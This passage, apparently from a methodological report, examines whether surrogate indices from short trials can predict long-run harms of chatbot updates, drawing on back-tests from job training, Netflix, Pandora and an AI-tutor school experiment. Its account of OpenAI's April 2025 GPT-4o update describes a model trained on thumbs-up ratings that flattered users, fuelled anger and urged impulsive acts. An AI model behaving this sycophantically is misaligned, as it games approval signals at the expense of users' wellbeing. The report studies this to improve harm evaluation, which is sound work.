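where, as before, Y is the twelve-month score, W the version and X the prior characteristics. If behaviour in week one reveals enough about loneliness, a formula that passes this test will vary with loneliness in the same way as the later score does. The company calculates h for everyone in its randomised trial, averages it in each group and takes the difference.

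The method requires several things that the surrogate index does not. The long-run records must show which version each person used, so the company could apply the method to an optional feature it launched a year ago but not to the release it is deciding on now, which nobody has used for that long. Week-one behaviour must affect later outcomes only through behaviour in weeks two and three, once the version and the hidden trait are taken into account. The measures in weeks one and four must be detailed enough to distinguish all the relevant levels of the hidden trait. People in the trial must also resemble past users in that trait, at least after allowing for known characteristics.

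Imbens and colleagues tested the method on the Californian job-training data. They used San Diego as the trial and Riverside as the long-run records. They selected people from Riverside so that education was linked to who got the training, then deleted education from the data. They used employment in the first six quarters to estimate the effect in the twentieth. With regularisation, the average error of their doubly robust version was 68% to 95% lower than that of a simple comparison of trained and untrained people in the records. The average error of an earlier method that allows for less confounding was 4% to 40% lower. Without regularisation, the new method was unstable, and in one setting its average error was more than four times that of the simple comparison.

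*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) covers the case where, as with the surrogate index, the long-run records don't include the treatment. The method also needs proxies for the hidden causes, so a company that suspects loneliness is one of them has to collect several good signs of it in both samples.

### Year-long data on AI users

All these methods require data on the same people's early behaviour and later outcomes. Two studies, both introduced earlier, have followed AI users for about a year.

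*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 participants in its Character.AI panel and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 362 days. It measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed. Lower well-being was linked mainly to engagement measured in the same, second survey. People who were using the chatbots more intensively at that point spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. A company making a prediction in week four cannot observe behaviour in month twelve, so it would need to know how answers to the first survey relate to later well-being.

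That link was weak. After allowing for earlier well-being, intensity at the first survey had a direct association of −0.03 standard deviations with well-being a year later, which could easily be chance, and an indirect association of −0.03 through continued use. Together they give a weight of about −0.06, so an update that raised intensity by 0.30 standard deviations would lower well-being by about 0.02 standard deviations, a very small effect. Because of hidden causes, the true weight could be larger or smaller.

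Heavier users and people with higher well-being were also less likely to return, so the panel lost many of the users a company would worry about most. Much of the loss occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure, but the people who returned may also have differed in unmeasured ways.

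Everyone had already used Character.AI for more than a month by the first survey, and half had used it for more than a year. The survey therefore doesn't correspond to a person's fourth week with a new system, and it missed people who had tried Character.AI and quickly given up. The platform may have changed its models or rules during the study, and the researchers had no way to find out.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* measured the outcome the invented company cares about. It followed up a five-week experiment from 2024, in which 89 people used one of four chatbots for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, and 60 carried on as usual. A year later, 114 of the 149 participants answered a questionnaire on problematic use.

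The best early predictor of problematic use a year later was how motivated people were to use AI at the end of the five weeks. The questions covered four motives: escaping from problems, having company, being entertained and getting things done. People one standard deviation higher in overall motivation scored 0.37 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale of problematic use. All four motives predicted problematic use, but the sample was too small to rank them. Age was the only personal characteristic that reliably predicted it, and older people reported more problems.

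Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties was even more closely related to problematic use than motivation was. It accounted for about 60% of the link between overall motivation and problematic use, compared with 18% for frequency of use. But the researchers asked about it only in the final survey, together with problematic use, so it is not yet known whether people who start using AI for emotional support in week four have more trouble in month twelve.

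A weight of 0.37 on motivation may be of little use anyway. Motivation was fairly stable over the 14 months of the study (the correlation between the first and last surveys was 0.73), so it may be a trait people already have when they start using the chatbot, and an update may hardly change it. In that case it belongs among the prior characteristics, whose coefficients drop out of the predicted effect in a randomised trial.

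Because the original study was an experiment, it could in principle provide a weight that isn't biased by hidden causes. The two groups did not differ detectably in problematic use a year later, but with groups of 69 and 45 people, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.26 points either way, more than a third of a standard deviation. The researchers also had no earlier measure of problematic use for comparison. Those who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have had a mental-health condition (74%, against 47% of those who stayed). Only seven of the 114 scored above the midpoint of the scale, so the data contain almost no information about severe problems.

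Neither dataset can supply weights for a release decision, because both are small and began with chatbots from 2024 or 2025, which behave differently from those companies are releasing now. They are more useful for planning a new study. The 2024 follow-up gives a company good reason to ask users early on why they use the chatbot and whether they use it to manage their feelings. At the Character.AI panel's return rate of 37%, a company would have to recruit about 13,500 people to get 5,000 complete records, and it would need to make a particular effort to keep the heaviest users in the study.

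## How the index has done when the long-run answer was known

There are no published predictions of AI harms to check, so the evidence on the index's accuracy comes from other fields, where researchers have *back-tested* it. They take an experiment that ran long enough to show the long-run effect, set the late results aside, predict them from the early ones, and see how far off the prediction is.

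### Job training in California

Athey and colleagues ran the most detailed back-test. In the late 1980s, California offered people on welfare a job programme called Greater Avenues to Independence, which the research organisation MDRC tested in a randomised trial in several counties. In Riverside, 4,405 people had access to the programme and 1,040 did not. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while other sites emphasised training more.

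Athey and colleagues used Riverside as the experimental sample and hid its long-run results. They used the 13,725 participants in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the observational sample, ignoring who had received the programme. The outcome was a person's average employment rate over the 36 quarters after the trial began. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters.

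The programme's true effect was 6.4 percentage points. The table compares the surrogate index's predictions of this effect with predictions that assume the average effect so far would last for all nine years. It also gives the results of the tests of surrogacy and comparability, with an asterisk marking those that are statistically significant. All figures are in percentage points.

| Quarters of data | Early effect extended | Surrogate index | Surrogacy test | Comparability test |
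|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.2* | 0.8 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 2.4* | −0.6 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | −1.0* |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.4 | −1.1* |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | −0.4 | −1.5* |

With one quarter of data, the index did much worse than extending the early effect. The programme raised employment by 4.9 points in the first quarter but by about 12.5 in the second, so most of its effect was still to come. An update that is still changing people's habits in week four would cause the same problem.

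With six quarters of data, the index was far better than extending the early effect, which gave nearly twice the true figure because the effect faded to about 2 points in the last three years. The index allowed for the fading because the records from the other sites showed how employment in the early quarters related to employment over the full nine years. It also predicted an earnings gain of $239 a quarter, close to the true gain of $249.

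The test was easier than it looks, because the first six quarters count towards the 36-quarter average and contribute about 2.0 of the 6.4 points. But the index still had to predict most of the average, since the effect over the other 30 quarters averaged about 5.3 points. The near-perfect match was also partly luck. The 95% interval for the true effect runs from 4.0 to 8.8 points, so an estimate a point or two higher or lower would also have been consistent with the data.

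The researchers also needed the nine-year results to learn that six quarters of data were enough and one quarter was not. A company in week four has no long-run results, so it can't check whether it has enough data.

### A failed test and a good estimate

The last two columns of the table report regression tests of surrogacy and comparability, in which a coefficient near zero counts as a pass. In the surrogacy test, the programme's coefficient shrank as Athey and colleagues added quarters of data. From the fifth quarter onwards, it was small enough, or nearly small enough, to be due to chance.

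Comparability passed its test with one quarter of surrogates, when the prediction was at its worst, since Riverside did not differ clearly from the other sites. It failed with five, six or twelve quarters, when the prediction was nearly right, because people in Riverside worked less than similar people elsewhere.

This is because a gap between the two samples doesn't make the predicted effect wrong if the gap is the same for everyone. In the invented trial, heavy users make up 50% of the people on the old version and 60% of those with the update. The company's records give average scores of 26 for heavy users and 20 for light users, so the company predicts an effect of 0.10 × 6 = 0.6 points. If everyone in the trial scores 2 points higher than the records imply, both groups' averages rise by 2 and the effect is still 0.6.

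But suppose heavy users in the trial score 30, while light users score 20 as expected. The true effect is then 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 points, and the prediction is too low. The test would find an average gap of about 2 points in both cases, so it can't show whether the gap biases the predicted effect. It could also find no average gap when heavy and light users differ from the records in opposite directions. A company with long-run data should check whether the gap changes with the surrogates by adding interactions to the regression.

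In Riverside the gap seems to have caused little error. The programme's coefficient in the surrogacy test estimates the direct effect, so adding it to the index's prediction should give the true effect if failures of comparability cause no error. The sum is 6.3 points with one quarter of data, 6.6 with three and 6.5 with six, all close to the true effect of 6.4. The poor early predictions therefore came almost entirely from failures of surrogacy.

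Comparability still matters. The programme had a large effect on the surrogates, so a gap between the samples that varied with the surrogates could have badly biased the estimate. Without assuming comparability, the worst-case bounds on the effect include both positive and negative values.

### Nine trials in development economics

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the index against the long-run results of nine randomised trials in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*. The treatments included cash grants in Uganda, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan, and the follow-ups lasted from five to twenty years. Bernard and colleagues learned the weights from each trial's own control group. This favours the index, because randomisation makes the control group similar to the people who got the treatment.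 A company that learned the weights from records of earlier users would have less reason to expect that similarity.

Even so, the index predicted only about half of the average effect. The true effects averaged 0.105 standard deviations of the long-run outcome, and the better versions of the index underestimated them by about 0.05 on average, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.10. The typical error of a single prediction was about 0.10, as large as the average effect.

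The most convincing explanation is that the surveys missed some of the ways the treatments affected long-run outcomes. Deworming, for example, might raise a child's later income through both schooling and social skills, and an index that includes only schooling would miss the effect through social skills. Bernard and colleagues also blame the regression for pulling each person's predicted outcome towards the average, but that alone would not bias the estimated effect, because predictions vary less than actual outcomes even when an index is valid.

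They also plotted predicted effects against measured ones and found an average slope of 0.3, where a perfect index would have a slope of 1. Noise in the measured effects could also flatten the line. Bernard and colleagues try to rule this out by plotting the prediction error against the measured effect, but the slope of that plot is always the first slope minus one, so it adds no new evidence, and the average shortfall is the more reliable result.

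The correlation between individuals' predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, and it had no clear relationship with the error in the estimated treatment effect. A company could therefore have an index that predicts very accurately which users will have trouble and still misjudge how an update affects them.

The index's average error was 0.06 for simple treatments and 0.11 for treatments that had several parts or varied from person to person. With only 16 treatments, this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the index may be less accurate for an update that changes a chatbot's tone and memory together. The error also tended to grow with the number of years between the surrogates and the outcome, but chance could explain this too. Researchers usually pay for long follow-ups when the early effects are promising and likely to last, so the nine trials may be easier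 to predict than most.

Adding prior characteristics made the predictions slightly worse, even though it should remove some confounding. Bernard and colleagues suspect that two errors had been cancelling out. For instance, leaving out household wealth makes schooling look more valuable than it is, which offsets some of the effect that the index misses. They advise against relying on errors to cancel out.

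They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. If that held for AI harms, the real harm would probably be larger than the predicted one. But individual errors varied a lot, and if they follow a bell curve, about three in ten predictions would be too high. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* explains that the index can also overestimate the effect on average if people with good early results later received further investment.

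### Launch and targeting decisions

Platforms often care more about whether to launch a change than about the exact size of its effect. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether two weeks of data would have led Netflix to the same decisions as nine weeks. The experiments compared 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms with the existing ones. The index, a linear autosurrogate, predicted an outcome's average over 63 days from its daily values over the first 14 days.

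The predicted effects were neither too high nor too low on average, and the two methods led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. However, high agreement is easier to reach when most changes have no clear effect, and the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. Large errors were also more common than they would be under a bell curve.

The results for successful versions are more informative. If Netflix had launched every version with a statistically significant gain on the index, 79% of those launches would also have had a significant gain at 63 days, and none would have turned out significantly worse. The launches would have included 65% of all the versions with a significant gain at 63 days.

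A streaming company can make up for missing a third of its good ideas by running more experiments. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it would need about 53% more, and shorter experiments would let it run up to four times as many.

A company testing for harms usually releases an update unless it finds clear evidence of harm. If the index misses a harm, the company therefore releases a harmful update, and further experiments don't undo that. If an index missed harms as often as the Netflix index missed gains, 35 of every 100 clearly harmful updates would pass. Netflix had no harmful launches, but it required evidence of a gain before any launch, so its record is weak evidence that an index would prevent harmful releases when a company releases by default.

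Netflix has also back-tested launch rules directly. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used 123 past experiments to estimate how much each of several rules would have raised its main long-term metric. A new combination of short-run metrics did better than the old one, and Netflix adopted it. An AI company with long-run data could likewise compare release rules by the total harm each would have allowed.

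In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) tested the index on a different decision, choosing which newspaper subscribers to offer a discount. In August 2018, the *Boston Globe* cut its price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks for 806 of its roughly 45,000 digital subscribers. The researchers predicted revenue over 18 months from six months of payments and reading habits, and used the predictions to choose which subscribers should get a discount. After the 18 months, they worked out whom they would have chosen using the actual revenue.

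The two targeting rules agreed on 72% of subscribers. The index-based rule earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more. This result is compatible with no loss or with a sizeable one, and Sigerson and colleagues note that the test had low statistical power.

The index did better here than early revenue alone. Targeting rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving nobody a discount. This is unsurprising, because a discount reduces revenue while it lasts, even if it persuades people to stay. An index based only on the first month also failed to beat giving nobody a discount, as no subscriber had yet had to decide whether to pay full price again.

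### Advertising at Pandora

When a treatment continues for a long time, its early effect can be much smaller than its long-run effect. In a 21-month experiment from 2014 to 2016, Pandora randomly assigned listeners to groups that heard an average of between 2.7 and 5.0 advertisements an hour. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed the results for almost 35 million people in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*.

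More advertising made people listen less, but the effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. A 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02% in the first month and by 0.07% by the end. A one-month experiment would have shown the right direction but only about a third of the effect.

Goli and colleagues checked whether Pandora could have learned the long-run effect from ordinary records, which is where many surrogate indices get their weights. They did not test a surrogate index itself. They applied several standard methods to about 18 million listeners in the experiment's control group, who heard the normal amount of advertising. The table gives the estimated change in listening time from one more advertisement an hour.

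| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Comparison allowing for age, postcode and earlier behaviour | −6.3% |
| Comparison using advertisers' demand in different regions and age groups | −11.5% |
| Changes over time in the same listeners | −6.6% |

All four observational estimates were too large, and controlling for more characteristics made the simple comparison worse. One cause is that advertisers limit how often a person hears the same advertisement. People who listen all day use up the advertisements available to them, so they hear fewer per hour. The records then make it look as if hearing fewer advertisements caused them to listen longer.

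For paid subscriptions, the observational estimate even had the wrong sign. In the experiment, one more advertisement an hour increased the share of listeners with a paid, advertising-free subscription by 0.14 percentage points, but the observational estimate suggested that advertising reduced subscriptions. Goli and colleagues note that economic theory could easily have explained the wrong result, because a more annoying free service might stop people from forming a listening habit. A weight in an index of harm can therefore have the wrong sign even when there is a sensible explanation for it.

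### Early effects with the wrong sign

Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where platform experts broadly agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. Sigerson and colleagues also cite a Microsoft team that could not find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But effects often change in size. An experiment with badges at Pinterest increased daily users by 7% at first and by only 2.5% later.

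The participants also agreed that a single autosurrogate is often hard to beat, though they mostly judged this by whether it led to the same decisions, which is easier than getting the size of the effect right. The development trials offer some support, since using only the surrogate most closely correlated with the outcome gave a typical error of 0.110 standard deviations, compared with 0.105 for a regression on all the surrogates. The Californian results are a counterexample. With six quarters of data, the early effect was almost twice the long-run effect, and the index corrected for this.

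According to the participants, autosurrogates can do poorly when the outcome is rare, when it has no obvious short-run version, or when the product is new or has changed radically. These exceptions matter for AI because a severe breakdown is rare, distress at losing a chatbot may have no early version, and a new underlying model can be a radical change.

Reversals of sign are more common in three areas: content quality, aggressive monetisation in games, and pricing. Games can earn more at first by pressing players to spend, but then lose those players. In pricing, Airbnb has found that differences in how far ahead guests book can give the short-run effect the wrong sign. The examples concerning quality are the most relevant to AI:

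| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | Activity rose within one month | Activity was lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
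| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

The first of these was an *integrity holdout*, in which Facebook removed some protections against low-quality content for a randomly chosen group of users. Switching off the terms that penalised clickbait and "adsfarm" content had the biggest effect. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and was shown about 0.4% more items. After two years, it was less active than other users. A team relying on one-month activity would have concluded that the protections were bad for the platform. An index that included signs of dissatisfaction might have revealed the problem, but this hasn't been tested.

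The belief that reversals are rare rests largely on professional experience, as Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge, because little systematic evidence is public. The participants thought that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, since they make better stories. But platforms might also miss reversals, because a change that looks good usually goes to everyone within weeks, and after that there is often no comparison group left for detecting one.

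### What carries over to AI harms

Content quality is the area closest to the slow harms of chatbots, because people may enjoy a flattering chatbot at first, as they enjoy clickbait, and be worse off later. Facebook's users became less active, so the problem eventually showed up in long-run activity. But someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may stay active for years, in which case activity would look good after one month and after two years. Researchers would then have to measure the harm itself to see that the user had ended up worse off.

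The other back-tests are further removed from AI harms, since most measure employment, revenue or use of a service. Companies and governments record those outcomes for almost everyone, whereas a score for problematic use depends on people answering a survey a year later. Most of the platform experiments also tested modest changes to an existing product. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* covers changes that remain in place after the trial. It reports that its method outperformed existing ones in two experiments at WeChat, each with more than a million users, but these were also experiments on a social network.

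An AI company could begin to fill this gap with a single long experiment. The workshop participants thought even a few such experiments were often worth the cost, because one is enough to start checking an index. The company should record its prediction before the long-run results arrive, so that it can't adjust the index to fit them.

One experiment would still be a weak test unless it was very large. Suppose the invented company predicts a rise of 1.8 points and keeps 2,200 people on each version for a year. It could estimate the index's error by comparing participants' actual scores with their predicted ones, but the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.43 points. If the longer memory had a direct effect of 1 point, the company would detect it only about two times in three. It would usually miss a direct effect of half a point, and might wrongly conclude that its index was accurate.

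## When a model update changes the link between short-run and long-run outcomes

An index that correctly predicted the harm from last year's update could still be wrong about this year's. It relies on the *short-to-long mapping*, which gives the average twelve-month score for each level of week-four behaviour. The company estimated that mapping from people who used an older model. If half an hour a day with the new model affects people differently than it did with the older one, the mapping no longer applies.

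Nobody seems to have measured how much the link between short-run and long-run outcomes changes over a year from one version of a chatbot to the next. But simple algebra gives the size of the resulting error, and a school experiment and a failed ChatGPT update show how the link can change.

### The size of the error

Write m_old(s, x) for the average twelve-month score of people who stay on the old version, among those with week-four outcomes s and prior characteristics x. Write m_new(s, x) for the same average among people who keep the update for the whole year. As before, S(1) and S(0) are the week-four outcomes a person would have with and without the update. The true effect is then

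true effect = E[m_new(S(1), X)] − E[m_old(S(0), X)]

The company can't know m_new in week four, since nobody has used the update for a year. It applies the old mapping to both groups instead:

predicted effect = E[m_old(S(1), X)] − E[m_old(S(0), X)]

If the records describe people on the old version correctly, the last term is the same in both lines. Subtracting leaves

true effect − predicted effect = E[m_new(S(1), X) − m_old(S(1), X)]

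So the error is the average gap between the new and old mappings, averaged over the week-four outcomes of people with the update. The factor of 4r(1 − r) in the earlier formula for the surrogacy error came from assuming that the records matched a mixture of the trial's two groups. Past users had only the old version, so the gap isn't multiplied by that factor here.

When both mappings are straight lines, the error has two parts:

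error = shift + (change in weights × average week-four outcomes with the update)

The shift is a direct effect, the extra harm that the update does to someone whose week-four behaviour is average for the old version. If the weights on short-run behaviour change, the same extra minutes of use do more or less harm than before.

In the invented example, the index had weights of 4 on daily use and −6 on time with others. The warm update raised use by 0.30 standard deviations and cut time with others by 0.10, so the predicted harm was 1.8 points. Suppose the correct weight on use after the update is 7. The prediction is then too low by (7 − 4) × 0.30 = 0.9 points, and the true harm is 2.7. If the chatbot's growing memory also has a direct effect of 2 points, the true harm is 4.7.

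The prediction can also have the wrong sign. Suppose the company tests a brisk update as well, which settles users' quarrels and decisions for them in one short reply. Use falls by 0.20 and time with others rises by 0.05, so the index gives

4 × (−0.20) + (−6) × 0.05 = −1.1

After the brisk update, people may come to depend on the chatbot to make up their minds, which minutes of use would not reveal. If this dependence adds 2 points of harm, the update does 0.9 points of net harm, even though it looks like an improvement.

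These figures depend on where the old and new lines cross. The 2.7 assumes that they cross at the old version's average use, say 30 minutes a day, so people who chat less than that do slightly better with the update. It may be more natural to assume that someone who never opens the chatbot comes to no harm, and that every minute of use now does more damage. One standard deviation is 20 minutes, so the weight has risen from 0.2 to 0.35 points per minute. People with the update average 36 minutes, which makes the error 36 × 0.15 = 5.4 points and the true harm 7.2. If an update like this left everyone's behaviour unchanged, its predicted effect would be zero, but it would do 30 × 0.15 = 4.5 points of harm.

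### Two tutors built on one model

The best evidence that a redesign can change the link between short-run and long-run outcomes comes from a high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand students in about fifty mathematics classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then everyone took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

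During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had one of two chat tools that looked much like ChatGPT, GPT Base or GPT Tutor. Both ran on GPT-4 and differed only in their hidden instructions. GPT Tutor's instructions included the correct solution, a list of common mistakes, and a rule to give hints but never the full answer.

The table gives grades as a percentage of full marks.

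| | Average without AI | Effect of GPT Base | Effect of GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the tutor | 28.4 | +13.7 | +36.1 |
| Exam, alone | 32.1 | −5.4 | −0.4 (could be chance) |

GPT Base raised practice grades by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had not used AI, while those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as students who had not used AI.

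If an evaluator had used practice grades as a surrogate for exam grades, with a weight learned from students without AI, the weight would almost certainly have been positive, because students with good grades the year before did better on both. With a weight of half an exam mark per practice mark, the index would have predicted gains of about 7 marks from GPT Base and 18 from GPT Tutor. These predictions would have been too high by about 12 marks for GPT Base and 18 for GPT Tutor, so the error would have been larger for GPT Tutor even though it did no detectable harm.

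The link between practice and exam grades depends on which change the developer makes, so a better weight wouldn't solve the problem. Students lost 0.39 exam marks for each practice mark they gained with GPT Base, and about 0.01 with GPT Tutor. If a developer replaced GPT Base with GPT Tutor, practice grades would rise by 22.4 marks and exam grades by 5.0, a gain of 0.22 exam marks per practice mark. The two tutors differed only in about a page of instructions.

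Bastani and colleagues looked for the reason in the students' messages. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time. When its reasoning was wrong, students did worse on that practice problem but no worse on the matching exam problem, as one would expect if they had copied the faulty method without learning it. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages, and over the sessions they increasingly asked for help or offered their own attempts.

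A practice grade earned with GPT Base therefore partly reflected GPT-4's work. It may also have been a worse predictor of which students would do well without help, since both tutors narrowed the differences between students in practice but not in the exam. If so, the weight on the practice grade changed as well as the level.

Asking the students would not have revealed the harm either. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, though they hadn't.

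The exam took place in the same session as the practice, so the experiment can't show whether the loss lasts. It does show that a redesign can change the mapping within an hour and a half. Over a year, the mapping has more time to change, but students also have more time to notice a problem and correct it.

Online platforms have the same difficulty with more ordinary changes. Hartog and colleagues used the 196 DoorDash experiments to compare how the control groups' early averages predicted their later averages with how early treatment effects predicted later ones. If surrogacy and comparability both held and the mapping were linear, the two relationships would have the same coefficients. The coefficients differed by far more than chance would explain (p = 0.000023). Some of the difference may come from noise, which is larger relative to treatment effects than to averages and pulls the treatment-effect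 coefficients towards zero. Hartog and colleagues also prove that one line fitted to the averages of treated and untreated groups together generally gives biased predictions unless both groups follow the same line.

### Training on the surrogate

A developer can break the link between short-run and long-run outcomes by training its model to improve a measure that the developer also uses as a surrogate. Sigerson and colleagues report an example of this *metric gaming* from a workshop participant. A platform might find that engagement on day 7 correlated with engagement on day 60 in past experiments. If it then sends people a notification every seven days, engagement on day 7 will rise, but for a reason that has little to do with whether people stay.

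Something similar seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write responses that reward signals score highly. This update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had found such feedback useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

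Before the launch, OpenAI A/B tested the update with a small number of users, measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

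The A/B test therefore included the same kind of rating that the training had pushed up. A thumbs-up had been a fair sign that the old model's answer helped, but once a model was trained to get thumbs-ups, one could equally mean that the answer had flattered the user.

The same thing could happen to the invented company. Suppose its records show that users who were one standard deviation more satisfied in week four scored 3 points lower on problematic use a year later, because satisfied users were mostly those whose problems the chatbot had solved. The company then trains an update on satisfaction ratings, which makes the chatbot flattering and raises satisfaction by 0.40 standard deviations. Based on the old records, the index predicts that problematic use will fall by 1.2 points. If satisfaction that comes from flattery doesn't reduce problematic use, the whole predicted drop is error,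 and training harder on the ratings would make the error bigger. A company that wants its index to stay usable should therefore keep some of the surrogates out of training.

The case is limited evidence. OpenAI published no figures, called its explanation an early assessment, and had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data. Nobody measured long-run harm, because the update lasted only a few days. The case does show that users can approve of a version that its developer soon judges to be bad for them.

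### New channels, new habits and unfamiliar behaviour

An update can also add a channel that the old model didn't have, such as the growing memory or voice. An index fitted to people who typed has a weight for minutes of typing, but a minute spent talking to an expressive voice may have a different effect. Recording the new behaviour isn't enough, because the old data contains no examples of it from which to estimate a weight. In the Turkish school, for example, the students without AI had no chatbot to ask for answers, so their records couldn't be used to estimate a weight for asking. People have to use the new feature for a year before the company can learn which outcomes tend to follow.

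Users' habits can change the link between short-run and long-run outcomes even if the model stays the same. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. Suppose each daily minute of personal conversation adds 0.4 points to the later score and a minute on anything else adds nothing. The weight on total daily minutes is then 0.2 points per minute if half of them are personal, and 0.35 if seven-eighths are.

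These weights come from the earlier example. The size of the error depends on whose habits have changed. If people on both versions now talk about personal matters more, the warm update's 6 extra minutes add 2.1 points of harm and the lost time with others adds 0.6, for a total of 2.7. If only people with the update talk about personal matters more, the total is 7.2. The company could guard against both errors by recording what people talk about and treating personal minutes and other minutes as separate surrogates.

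Finally, the update may produce behaviour that is rare in the records, which violates the overlap requirement. Sigerson and colleagues note that weights learned from past experiments have this problem too, because a new change can have short-run effects far outside the range of the long experiments. GPT Tutor raised the average practice grade by more than a standard deviation, to a level that relatively few students reached without AI. An index would have relied heavily on those few students, who were probably the strongest in the school.

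### Exposure that continues after the trial

A deployed model is a *persistent treatment*: unlike a job-training course, it keeps affecting people after the evaluation window closes. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) shows that the index captures exposure only until the company measures the surrogates. In effect, it estimates the harm from using the update for four weeks and then returning to the old version, not the harm from continued use.

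The difference is easiest to see in two steps. Let a person's *state* be everything relevant about their behaviour and circumstances at a given time. The average score at month twelve depends on people's states in week four, on how those states develop afterwards, and on how much harm goes with each later state. With the subscript 1 for the update and 0 for the old version, the average for people with the update is

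truth: Σ P₁(week-four state) × P₁(later state | week-four state) × E₁[Y | later state]

index: Σ P₁(week-four state) × P₀(later state | week-four state) × E₀[Y | later state]

where the sums run over all possible week-four and later states. The index starts from the right place, since it uses the week-four behaviour of people who have the update. From then on it treats them as users of the old version. It therefore misses any change in how behaviour develops after week four, and any change in the harm that goes with a given behaviour at month twelve. Together these make up the gap between the old and new mappings.

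Suppose that extra daily use fades by half each month on the old version, and that each month with the update adds 0.30 standard deviations. After one month, people with the update are 0.30 above the old average. An index fitted to the old records would predict that almost none of this extra use remains at month twelve, which would be correct if they went back to the old version. If they keep the update, extra use rises to 0.45 in the second month and 0.525 in the third, and levels off at 0.60.

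*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out that the surrogate index is still right if continued exposure adds nothing, for instance because an update changes people's habits in the first weeks and has no influence of its own after that. Tran and colleagues may therefore go too far in concluding that surrogacy cannot reasonably hold for treatments like these. In their own simulation of patients with sepsis, the index was accurate for ventilation, where the length of treatment made no difference to the outcome. When ventilation was combined with antibiotics, the benefit grew with the length of treatment, and the index missed the growth. A chatbot that learns more about its user every week seems closer to the combined treatment.

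### Projecting forward from the trial

Tran and colleagues propose using the trial itself to learn how people's states change, then projecting those changes forward. Their method needs no records of earlier users, so it avoids the problem of old weights. For each participant, the company needs the state before the trial, the model version, the harm during the trial, and the state at the end.

In the example of fading use, the company would compare each participant's use before the trial with their use a month later. On the old version, it would find

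next month's extra use = 0.5 × this month's extra use

and with the update

next month's extra use = 0.30 + 0.5 × this month's extra use

It can estimate the 0.5 within each group because participants start at different levels. Applying the update's equation repeatedly gives 0.30, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, approaching the correct value of 0.60.

With many measures and curved relationships, Tran and colleagues borrow a tool from reinforcement learning called the *Q function*. It gives the total future harm to a person who is in state s now and keeps version w for good:

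q(s, w) = E[harm this month | s, w] + d × E[q(next month's state, w)]

The discount factor d is a number slightly below 1 that gives later months less weight. The effect of keeping the update is the average over people's starting states of

(1 − d) × [q(s, update) − q(s, old version)]

Multiplying by 1 − d turns the total into a weighted monthly average. The target is therefore harm over the whole period, with more weight on the early months, rather than just the score at month twelve.

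The projection makes three strong assumptions of its own. Under the *Markov property*, the next state depends only on the present state and version, so the state has to include everything about a person's history that still affects what happens next. *Stationarity* requires the difference between the groups to keep developing by the same rules as in the trial. Overall levels may drift, for example with the seasons, if they drift equally in both groups. Finally, every state that people could reach later must already occur in the trial, on both versions.

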